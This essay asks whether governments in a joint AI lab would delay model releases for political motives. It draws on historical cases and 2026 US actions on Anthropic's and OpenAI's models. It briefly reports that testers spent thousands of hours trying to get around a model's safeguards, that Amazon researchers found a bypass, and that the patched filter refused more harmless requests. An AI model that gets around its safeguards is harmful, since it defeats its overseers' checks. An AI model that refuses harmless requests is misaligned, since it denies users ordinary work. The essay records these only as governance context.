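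The Council missed the 2025 target too. It finished its second reading of the draft in July 2025, but the text was still full of brackets marking disputed passages, according to IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep-Sea Mining Code* (2025).

#### The American route

By then The Metals Company had turned to the United States, which never joined the Law of the Sea convention and licenses American companies to mine in international waters under its own 1980 law. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up these licenses, and the company's American subsidiary applied within days. The company could now go ahead with only one government's approval, after its push had stalled among 170 members.

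American regulators have since moved quickly. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced a case that challenges the agency's certification of the company's exploration application and accuses the agency of withholding environmental studies that the public had a right to review. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company said in November it expected a decision on both exploration and commercial mining by mid-December. That month the administration also auctioned mining leases in US waters off American Samoa, days after a judge found that regulators had broken wildlife law. Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026) reported that conservation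 groups had vowed to have the leases voided.

The Authority's rules were still unfinished after its Council met in July 2026, and 43 governments supported a moratorium (Hutchins, *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework... again*, 2026). Members unanimously backed the Authority's exclusive right to regulate the international seabed, but some worried about the delays (IISD, *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules*, 2026). NORI and another contractor have also taken the Authority to court. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes these as the first contentious cases before the tribunal's seabed chamber and the first to test the legal limits of the Authority's discretion.

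So Nauru's push has failed inside the Authority so far, but its corporate partner may get what it wanted from a government that isn't a member. A joint lab would be somewhat better protected against this. The Metals Company already had its ships and equipment and needed only permission, whereas a member that left a joint lab would also need the model. The lab could make the model hard to take by dividing control of the weights, as Forethought proposes. But staff and private partners could leave with much of their knowledge, and a large member could offer them a national program to join.

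### A caution from Challenger

Timing alone can make a political motive look more certain than it is. On the morning of 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board, including Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher whom NASA had chosen for the much-publicized flight. President Ronald Reagan was due to give the State of the Union address that evening. NASA had postponed the launch several times, then launched in unusual cold against the advice of engineers. Many people suspected that the White House had wanted McAuliffe in orbit for the speech.

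The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, looked into this. It questioned under oath the officials who made the launch decision, and collected sworn statements from others who played smaller parts in it. All denied any outside pressure. According to one rumor, the crew was to speak to the president live during the address. Commission investigators interviewed everyone who would have had to arrange such a link, and each said none had been planned. NASA also did not schedule such broadcasts for a crew's first 48 hours in space. The commission concluded that NASA officials had made the decision alone.

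Reagan had appointed the commission, and people who had given in to pressure would have had reason to deny it. Still, the investigators had powers that a joint lab's members would probably lack, and they found no evidence of such pressure, even though the timing of the launch fitted that explanation almost perfectly.

The commission found plenty of pressure from NASA's own schedule. The agency had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The country relied on the shuttle for most of its launches, which created what the commission called a "relentless pressure" to fly more often. Spare parts were in short supply, and crews had less and less time to train.

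This pressure affected how managers treated the evidence. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had shown heat damage on every earlier launch below 61°F (16°C), but on only four of the 21 launches at or above that temperature. The night before the accident, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's management overruled its engineers. In the commission's view, it did so to accommodate a major customer. A Thiokol manager testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

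A joint lab could make the same mistake without any government pushing for a date. If its members had promised one another a certain number of releases a year, managers might demand proof of danger before delaying one. A government that wanted a release before an election would then need to do very little to get it.

### Which gave way, the date or the tests?

| Case | What gave way | Could anyone undo it? | Evidence of an electoral motive |
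|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Readiness: Johnson's government announced it with development problems unresolved | Yes, after more than eight years | An insider's account, partly guesswork |
| Missile defense, 2004 | Testing: no intercept attempts between the order and the vote | Yes in principle, but later governments enlarged it | Inferred from the date |
| Seabed mining | The date: still no mining under the Authority | Not the damage from mining, since the metal deposits take millions of years to form | None; the motive was income |
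| *Challenger* | The engineers' warning | No | The inquiry looked for political pressure and found none |

The date slipped only in the seabed case, where the government that wanted it needed other governments to agree. That fits the idea that partners restrain a government pushing for an early date, but three cases are far too few to establish it, and the missile programs differed from seabed mining in many other ways. The Authority's members could also let the date pass easily because no application arrived. If NORI had applied in July 2023, some members would have argued that the treaty left them no choice.

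Governments were not reliably more cautious when a decision was hard to reverse. Mining was the least reversible of the three projects, and the Authority held back. But *Challenger*'s managers could not undo a launch either, and they went ahead. In the missile cases, the equipment was easy enough to dismantle, but contracts, military support and fear of looking weak on defense kept it in place. A hosted AI model that ministries and companies relied on might stay in place for similar reasons.

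Evidence about motives came too late to affect any of these decisions. Halperin published five years after the Sentinel speech, and McNamara spoke plainly about the political pressure only after twenty years. The *Challenger* inquiry came much sooner, but only because of a fatal accident. Partners who wanted proof of an electoral motive before refusing an early date would rarely get it in time.

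## Why would a member block a release that the others want?

A government that blocks a release may deny something useful to most of its own citizens, so it needs a strong reason. In the invented example, the reason was one industry's losses, which moved the government's preferred date back by about three and a half months. The example assumed that the government would side with the industry. Economists who study resistance to new technology have tried to explain when governments do this.

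### Losing income and losing power

*Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996) models an economy in which some people would lose if a better technology replaced the current one. As long as these people have enough political influence, they get the new technology prohibited. The economy adopts it only as they leave, and the people who then profit from it have the same reason to resist the next one. In the model, this produces a long cycle of stagnation and growth.

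Krusell and Rios-Rull's *Choosing Not To Grow* (1992), an earlier draft, shows how people whose skills lose value can win a vote against growth, but it assumes that nobody can trade votes. Members of a joint lab could trade theirs. If a release would bring nine members 10 units each and cost the tenth member 5, the nine could together pay the tenth 6 units and everyone would be better off. If a member blocks a release only because it would lose income, the others should therefore be able to buy its consent fairly cheaply, provided they can estimate the loss.

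*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the groups that block a new technology are often those that have power and fear losing it, rather than those that would only lose income. People without power can't stop the technology, and people who expect to keep their power have little reason to, because they can tax the gains. Groups that fear losing power are hard to win over with payments, because once they have lost it they can't make anyone keep paying.

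Their follow-up, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), finds that elites block development only when they face limited political competition and feel threatened. It offers this as a reason landed aristocrats in Russia and Austria-Hungary held back industry in the nineteenth century while Britain, Germany and the United States industrialized. It also finds that threats from abroad can make elites less inclined to block development. By that reasoning, EFAI's members would block releases less often than MAGIC's, because EFAI will have rivals and MAGIC would have none.

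The theory is about whether whole countries industrialize, though. Democracies with fierce political competition still protect farmers, carmakers and pharmacists, so some members of a lab run by democracies would probably block releases to protect particular industries.

### Who might ask a lab to wait?

A general AI system would threaten many occupations at once, and some member states depend on those occupations more than others. A country that exports accounting, translation or customer support could lose more than one that mainly buys these services. Doctors and lawyers are well placed to resist a release because their professional bodies already help decide who may do their work. A national AI company might have the most to lose, because a lab that offered a better model cheaply would take its customers.

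Some objections would be more about power than income. An intelligence agency that already has early access to the model might not want everyone else to have it. A government that depends on controlling the news might fear what its citizens could do with open weights. Neither is likely to give its reason openly.

All of these groups could ask for more testing. The people who would lose from a system often know best how it could fail. A medical association whose members would lose patients to a model might correctly warn that the model misses rare diseases. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, because illegal liquor sellers and devout churchgoers both favor a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. The churchgoers sincerely believe the respectable argument they provide for the ban.

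A lab's staff would see a request for another month of tests and a list of plausible dangers. They could check whether the dangers were real, but a real danger can still be a pretext. There is always something left to test. A tester also risks more by dismissing a warning that turns out to be right than by agreeing to another month.

### Intelsat and the Symphonie satellite

Intelsat, the satellite organization that Forethought takes as its template for a joint lab, began in 1964 as a single global system. The United States started with about 60% of the votes, and the rules kept its share above half, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). It also had a large commercial interest in Intelsat, which by 1972 was getting 52% of its capital from the United States and spending 92% of its money there.

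France and West Germany, both members of Intelsat, agreed in 1967 to build two communications satellites of their own, called Symphonie. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) records two objections that supporters of the single system made to separate regional ones. They argued on technical grounds that a second system's radio signals would interfere with Intelsat's. They also argued on economic grounds that it would draw away traffic, and that Intelsat had to cover its own costs while governments could subsidize a regional system. Experience then showed that operators could probably avoid the interference, but the economic opposition continued. This suggests that the technical argument had not been the main one. The economic argument wasn't purely selfish, though, since Intelsat also served poorer countries.

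Intelsat's members reached a compromise in the permanent agreement they negotiated from 1969 to 1971. Article XIV let a member set up a separate international system if the system was technically compatible with Intelsat's and would not cause the organization "significant economic harm". The agreement did not define that phrase, and negotiators had chosen "significant" as a middle ground between "substantial" and "any". Intelsat's findings under the article were only recommendations, and it could not punish a member that ignored them.

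#### The American conditions

The United States had more leverage than the clause gave it, because Europe had no working rocket that could put such a satellite into its planned orbit. A 1965 presidential directive barred American help that would significantly encourage separate satellite systems. In 1968 Symphonie's managers asked NASA to launch both satellites. NASA agreed to do so for a fee, provided that the project was experimental and that any later use of the satellites followed Intelsat's rules. The managers took this as a refusal to launch a commercial system.

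Later American offers concerned European regional satellites in general, and they changed the vote that Intelsat would have to take.

| Date | American terms |
|---|---|
| October 1968 | Launch Symphonie for a fee, as an experiment; later use must follow Intelsat's rules |
| October 1970 | Launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat rejects it, which Europeans took to require a two-thirds vote against |
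| February 1971 | Launch only if two thirds vote in favor |
| June 1974 | Launch Symphonie as an experiment; commercial use must conform to Intelsat's decisions |

If all 77 Intelsat members voted, Europe would have needed 26 votes under the October 1970 terms and 52 under the February 1971 terms. The change followed pressure from the American aerospace industry and from Comsat, the private company that managed Intelsat and held the American share. Although the Intelsat agreement made the organization's findings advisory, the United States added in September 1971 that it would treat the vote as binding, which gave the members a veto.

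The Europeans were not entirely candid either. According to the CIA memo, France and West Germany called Symphonie purely experimental to qualify for American help, while unofficially acknowledging that it was the first phase of a working system.

#### How Europe responded

Symphonie's managers chose a European rocket, Europa II, which was riskier and more expensive. The rocket failed in November 1971, and its sponsors canceled it in April 1973. The managers then asked the Americans and the Soviets for a launch, and accepted the American conditions in June 1974. The first satellite went up on an American Delta rocket that December, according to ArianeGroup's *Symphonie 1*.

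In July 1973, ministers from ten European countries approved a new rocket, later named Ariane. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* attributes the program to the American refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause", but that was probably only one of the reasons. European governments had been trying to build a joint launcher since the early 1960s, and France also wanted independence from the United States for military and political reasons. Still, uncertainty about American launches strengthened the French case against British ministers who thought it cheaper to keep buying American rockets. Ariane later won most of the world market for commercial launches.

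The American conditions restricted how Europe could use Symphonie more than they delayed its launch. By the end of 1970, the launch had already slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973, which the CIA blamed on technical problems and the rule that French and German companies must get equal shares of the work. A joint lab member that controlled the supply of chips or computing power could act as the United States did, allowing a release but only for research or only within certain countries. It would be harder to accuse that member of blocking the release, because the release would happen on time.

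In November 1984, when American companies wanted to compete with Intelsat, President Ronald Reagan declared that separate international satellite systems were in the national interest. The United States had opposed competition while it was the main beneficiary of Intelsat's monopoly, and it changed its position once its own firms stood to gain.

### Europe's stalled crop approvals

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. A company that wanted to sell one applied to a single member state, whose experts assessed the crop. If other states objected, the European Commission put a draft decision to a committee of national representatives and then, if necessary, to the Council of Ministers. If the Council failed to act within three months, the Commission was supposed to adopt the decision itself.

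In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would act to suspend new approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU had rules on labeling and tracing them. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, and 26 were enough to block a decision. That minority could not have stopped approvals alone, because the law required the Commission to go ahead when the Council was deadlocked. But the Commission chose not to push the approvals through, and in some cases it failed to send drafts on to the next stage. France also blocked two types of oilseed rape without a vote. The EU had approved them in 1997, but France, which had handled the applications, never issued the final written consent.

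The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. WTO rules let a country require safety approval for food and crops, but its approval procedures must be "undertaken and completed without undue delay". The panel that heard the case had to decide what made a delay undue.

#### The undue delay test

The panel held in 2006 that whether a delay is justified depends on whether the government has a good reason for it, not on its length. A government may take as long as it reasonably needs to decide with adequate confidence whether a product meets its requirements, and it is not responsible for time that the applicant wastes. The panel therefore examined each application stage by stage to see what the authorities had been doing and why.

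The EU's first general justification was that its existing law was inadequate, so it was sensible to wait for the new rules. Its second was that the science was uncertain and still developing, which called for caution. The panel rejected both. A government that considers its law inadequate can still reach a decision, for instance by refusing the product or approving it with conditions. It can also reach a decision when the science is uncertain, and if caution could justify any postponement, the duty to avoid undue delay would mean nothing. The panel did accept that a temporary halt to all approvals might be justified if new evidence cast doubt on every such product and the authorities needed time to assess it.

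The WTO panel on Europe's approval of biotech crops found undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe or find that Europe had treated foreign products worse than its own. The panel could therefore identify unjustified delays without anyone having to prove that Europe meant to protect its own producers.

A protectionist motive would have been difficult to prove. American seed companies lost sales, and some European farmers faced less competition. But European biotech companies were among the applicants, so the halt also hurt part of Europe's own industry. Many voters had also stopped trusting official assurances about food after the British government acknowledged in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. The governments that blocked approvals may have been more worried about how those voters would react than about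 protecting any industry.

The halt had ended before the ruling. In May 2004, after the Council failed to agree, the Commission used a power it had left unused for years to approve a type of genetically modified sweet corn. In 2015 the EU let each country ban the growing of an approved crop on its own territory, and more than half did. A joint lab could similarly let a reluctant member keep a hosted service out of its own market while the others went ahead. That would not work for open weights, because anyone can copy them across a border.

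### The shipping vote of October 2025

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that regulates shipping, which produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 its members approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The framework's two main parts are a global standard for cleaner fuel and a price on emissions (IMO, 2025). Ships that missed their targets would have had to buy "remedial units", with the money going into a fund. Members met again in London that October to adopt the framework formally.

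IMO members postponed the decision on the net zero framework by a year instead of adopting it. Singapore moved the delay and Saudi Arabia asked for a vote on it, according to Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell of the law firm Wotton Kearney. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions (CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework*). So 45% of the countries taking part were enough to put off a plan that had passed easily six months earlier. Adoption needed two thirds of the votes, but a delay needed only a simple majority of those voting yes or no. Voting for a delay also let a government avoid saying whether it opposed the plan. NE Global's *The IMO gets a taste of Trump’s “America First” foreign policy* reports that China, which had supported carbon pricing, voted for the delay, and that Greece, Cyprus and Japan abstained.

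#### The pressure on delegates

The United States had announced its opposition in August in the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (US Department of Energy, 2025). TerraDaily reported that a week before the vote, three US cabinet members threatened governments that supported the framework with visa restrictions, commercial penalties and a ban on their ships in American ports. They also said they were considering sanctions on officials.

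Some of the pressure was apparently personal. Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues spoke to eight European envoys, officials and observers, who confirmed that delegates had reported personal threats (*US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, 2025). One official said negotiators were summoned to the American embassy and told that relatives could lose their visas. These sources were anonymous, and some had not been in the room. But the head of the IMO, Arsenio Dominguez, said publicly that he had never experienced an IMO meeting like this one in 28 years (AFP, *UN regulator says shipping still wants to decarbonize*, 2025).

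The public threats make the American role in the delay unusually clear, but they don't show how many votes they changed. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) suggests that the framework might well have lost an adoption vote, so some of its supporters could see the delay as a victory. According to the article, the United States wanted to protect consumers and the competitiveness of its merchant fleet. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had an obvious interest in the fuel ships burn now.

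#### What happened to the one-year delay

The members did not return to the framework when the year ended. A working group in November 2026 ended without an agreed text, although most of the countries that spoke still backed the original design (Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026)). On 4 December the IMO closed its next meeting without a vote. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an American official had again threatened sanctions, this time on ships and cargo from supporting states.

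The meeting produced a three-page outline instead of the framework, which will be the basis for a new legal text in April 2027. It would replace the framework's two levels of targets with one, at least at first, and let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that some of those investments could earn a return, so a company might profit from missing its targets. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned.

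Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a result at the expense of unity could complicate carrying out the rules later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). That is a reasonable concern in an organization that depends on its members to enforce what they agree. But this dependence also lets a minority willing to withhold cooperation win concessions by waiting.

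The framework is a regulation rather than a product, so blocking it kept a restriction from taking effect. But the procedure is similar to a joint lab's. A member that could not get a release rejected might propose to discuss it again in three months, and governments that didn't want to offend anyone could agree. By then, they might be negotiating over a weaker model or a narrower group of users.

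### When is blocking prudent?

A member who blocks a release may still be right to do so. A delay is usually easier to reverse than a release, so if the members are unsure whether a system is safe, keeping the choice open has value even when an immediate release looks worthwhile on average.

Suppose a release is worth 150 units if the system is sound but does 1,000 units of harm if it has a serious flaw, and the chance of a flaw is 10%. Releasing it now is worth 35 units on average (0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 1,000). Suppose two more months of testing would lose 20 units but would certainly reveal any flaw, in which case the lab would cancel the release. Waiting is then worth 115 units on average (0.9 × 150 − 20). Even with less reliable tests, waiting is better as long as they have more than a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw that exists.

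The case for blocking a release is much weaker if the lab hosts the service and can withdraw it. If withdrawal limited the harm from a flaw to 100 units, releasing now would be worth 125 units, and even perfect tests would not justify the wait.

The case for delay also depends on learning something in the meantime. The WTO panel reasoned similarly when it asked what European authorities had done with the time they took. A member that blocks a release to protect an industry has little interest in what the tests find, and may prefer that they settle nothing. But if the lab tests properly, the group learns just as much whatever the member's motive was.

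### What delay costs

A delay is easy to reverse only if someone can end it. Europe's halt was supposed to last until new rules were ready, and it lasted more than five years. The IMO's one-year postponement has already grown to at least two years. Governments that wanted the first delay usually want another when it expires, and they have already shown that they can get one.

Some of the losses are permanent even if the decision is later reversed. Greenhouse gases that ships emit in the meantime stay in the atmosphere, and island states that contributed little to them bear much of the damage. According to Carbon Brief, Tuvalu's foreign minister has said the islands are willing to take the dispute elsewhere, for example to the International Court of Justice. Shipowners who ordered cleaner vessels early may have to compete with others who didn't. If a joint lab held back a system that detected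 cancers earlier, some patients who might have lived would die, but nobody could say which ones. Those patients can't lobby a government as effectively as an industry that knows exactly what it would lose.

Outsiders can also overtake an organization that waits. Farmers in North and South America planted vast areas of modified crops while Europe hesitated, and in 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. If open models were only a few months behind a joint lab's, the lab would have much less time than Europe did. Blocking its release would not protect any industry for long, and it would reduce what the lab could earn and the terms it could demand.

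Blocking a release can lead the other members to build a competing system. Europe had several reasons for building the Ariane rocket, but doubts that it could rely on American launches made the cost easier to justify. A member that repeatedly blocked releases would give its partners a similar reason to build their next system without it.

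## Are governments already influencing when AI systems are released?

Governments have already changed when several AI systems reached the public, mostly by delaying them or limiting who could use them. In June 2026 the US government forced one company to withdraw two new models and persuaded another to restrict a launch, citing security both times. Nobody has shown an electoral motive for these decisions, or for the Chinese and European measures that affected AI in the same period. These cases involve frontier models, so they are closer to a joint lab's work than satellites or shipping are. But a government dealing with a private company doesn't have to outvote other governments, as it might at a joint lab.

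### Claude Mythos Preview

The American AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In testing, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic feared that hackers would exploit this ability, so the company itself set the first limit on the release, offering the model only to selected organizations that could use it to repair software.

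The White House was soon negotiating to use Anthropic's Mythos in federal agencies, even while the government was trying to blacklist the company as a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two weeks later, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model, which would have brought the total to about 120.

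Officials objected over security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The security concern had some basis because unauthorized users had accessed the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. On computing power, Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

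The second objection suggests a less public motive. If computing power was short, each new customer might have slowed the government's own use of the model. This is only an inference, but it fits the pattern of a government that wants its own agencies to have early use and everyone else to wait longer. The opposition had no legal force, and by early June Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*), though it is unclear whether officials had changed their minds.

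### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump then signed the White House's order on pre-release testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. They can work with officials to choose those partners, but they still set the date of that release themselves.

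An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14 (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that it could make American companies less competitive (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The administration also considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. Trump said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China (Roll Call, 2026).

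The president explicitly stated that international rivalry was the motive. But both versions of the review were voluntary and set only a maximum length, so cutting that maximum from 90 days to 30 did not necessarily bring any release forward.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards.

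Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable stayed offline until 1 July.

The government used export control law to stop a release ten days after promising that its new review would be voluntary. Trump's executive order had ruled out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory license, but it left departments' existing powers under other laws, including export control law, untouched.

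Officials did not explain the order in any detail when they sent it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific security concern. Three explanations emerged afterwards:

- Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials (Fortune (2026)).
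- The White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a source quoted by Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.
- David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been uncooperative when officials asked the company to fix the problem (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*).

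All three concern security, but they don't justify the same action. A way around Fable's safeguards is a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Chinese access to Mythos is a better reason to restrict Mythos 5, but a weaker reason to withdraw Fable.

Anthropic also disputed the evidence. It tested the technique in Amazon's report and found that several weaker models already on the market could identify the same software flaws. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in the field thought the action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

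Retaliation is a possible political motive. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Amodei had resisted several of the administration's demands, reportedly including a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But no published evidence shows that officials meant to punish the company, and within two weeks they had restricted its main rival too.

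On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Some outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this was analysis, not the official explanation.

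#### What a similar order would do to a joint lab

An export order could override a joint lab's vote. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter ending the controls. The letter covered "deemed exports", which means sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the country. A joint lab would have foreign staff and foreign owners by design. If its data centers were in the United States, the American government could, whatever the partners had agreed, cut them off from their own model within hours.

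If the host country shut out a partner, neither the divided weights nor the shutdown switches in Forethought's design would keep the model running for that partner.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

In late June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. The stated reason was again security. OpenAI agreed and gave roughly 20 customers access on 26 June.

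Accounts of the arrangement differ. An Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne refers to customers approved by the administration. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. When the restrictions ended, a White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company had never needed permission (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

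OpenAI could legally have refused, but the request was harder to turn down because the government had just taken its main rival's best models off the market. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) had quoted a person familiar with that case who described the result as "a de-facto licensing regime." An administration official said in the same report that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. Stone found similar informal influence at the IMF.

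The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the restricted launch. As in the invented example, a delay that short does little harm if testers use the time well.

The list of approved customers may have mattered more than the date. A company on it could use the new model two weeks before its competitors, and OpenAI didn't publish the names, so outsiders could not check whether officials had favored anyone. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were deciding access company by company without any law or oversight. No evidence of favoritism has emerged, but a joint lab that used staged access would have to decide who chooses the first users as well as when they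 start.

The administration seems to have continued this practice. In July it began deciding which organizations could use future frontier models, according to two people quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. The White House told CNBC that it did not approve companies' releases.

### Who gets to test first?

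CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models before release. CAISI does so under voluntary agreements with developers and looks for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026)). Neither institute can make a company submit a model or wait for the results, and their findings don't bind their governments. American testers had examined Fable before its launch, but the Commerce Department still ordered restrictions three days after the launch. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

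In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That is a reasonable concern if a model can find flaws in government software. The delay would also give American agencies a head start over a close ally, but the reporting does not show that this was the aim.

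If one member of a joint lab could test a model before the others, it could delay the release by testing slowly. It could also press for a quick vote while no other government had seen the results. A rule giving all members' testers access on the same day would remove both advantages.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight.

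On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, so a company could miss every deadline it publicly promised to meet without breaking the law.

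These deadlines apply to the companies' safety procedures and don't set a release date for any model. An auditor might find a problem and advise a delay, but the reported commitments don't give the auditor or the government the right to impose one. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, which could change this (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

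| American measure | What the government can do | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Examine a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, if the developer agrees | Participation, or a later release |
| CAISI testing | Test models for national security risks under voluntary agreements | Submission of a model, or a wait for results |
| Export controls | Legally bar foreigners from using a model | Withdrawal from American users, unless the company can't separate them from foreigners |
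| White House accord | Press companies to meet agreed deadlines for audits and controls | Compliance with any of its terms |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the signing that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended. The ceremony took place five weeks before the midterm elections, which suggests that the administration may have wanted to look responsible in time for the vote. As with the 2004 missile defense deadline, the date is the only evidence of this.

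### What the Pentagon has demanded

The Defense Department has pressed developers over how it may use their models, rather than when they release them. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and in early 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, citing national security. Since the designation followed a failed negotiation, it looks like an attempt to force Anthropic to accept the department's terms, and other companies could see that they might be penalized for refusing. OpenAI's agreement lets the department use its system for "all lawful purposes", subject to safety and oversight procedures (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*).

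The blacklisting worked against other parts of the same government. Agencies that wanted Mythos for cybersecurity looked for exemptions because they did not want the Pentagon's dispute to restrict them. A member of a joint lab could be divided in the same way, with its cybersecurity agency asking for early access while its defense ministry holds up a release to win better terms. Its partners might not know which of the two spoke for the government.

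### Chinese chips and European deadlines

China has more formal control over releases than the United States does. Since 2023, it has required companies to file generative AI services with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, as SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* notes. This lets officials hold back a service before the public can use it. The government is only partly responsible for the scarcity of foreign models in China, because OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve users there.

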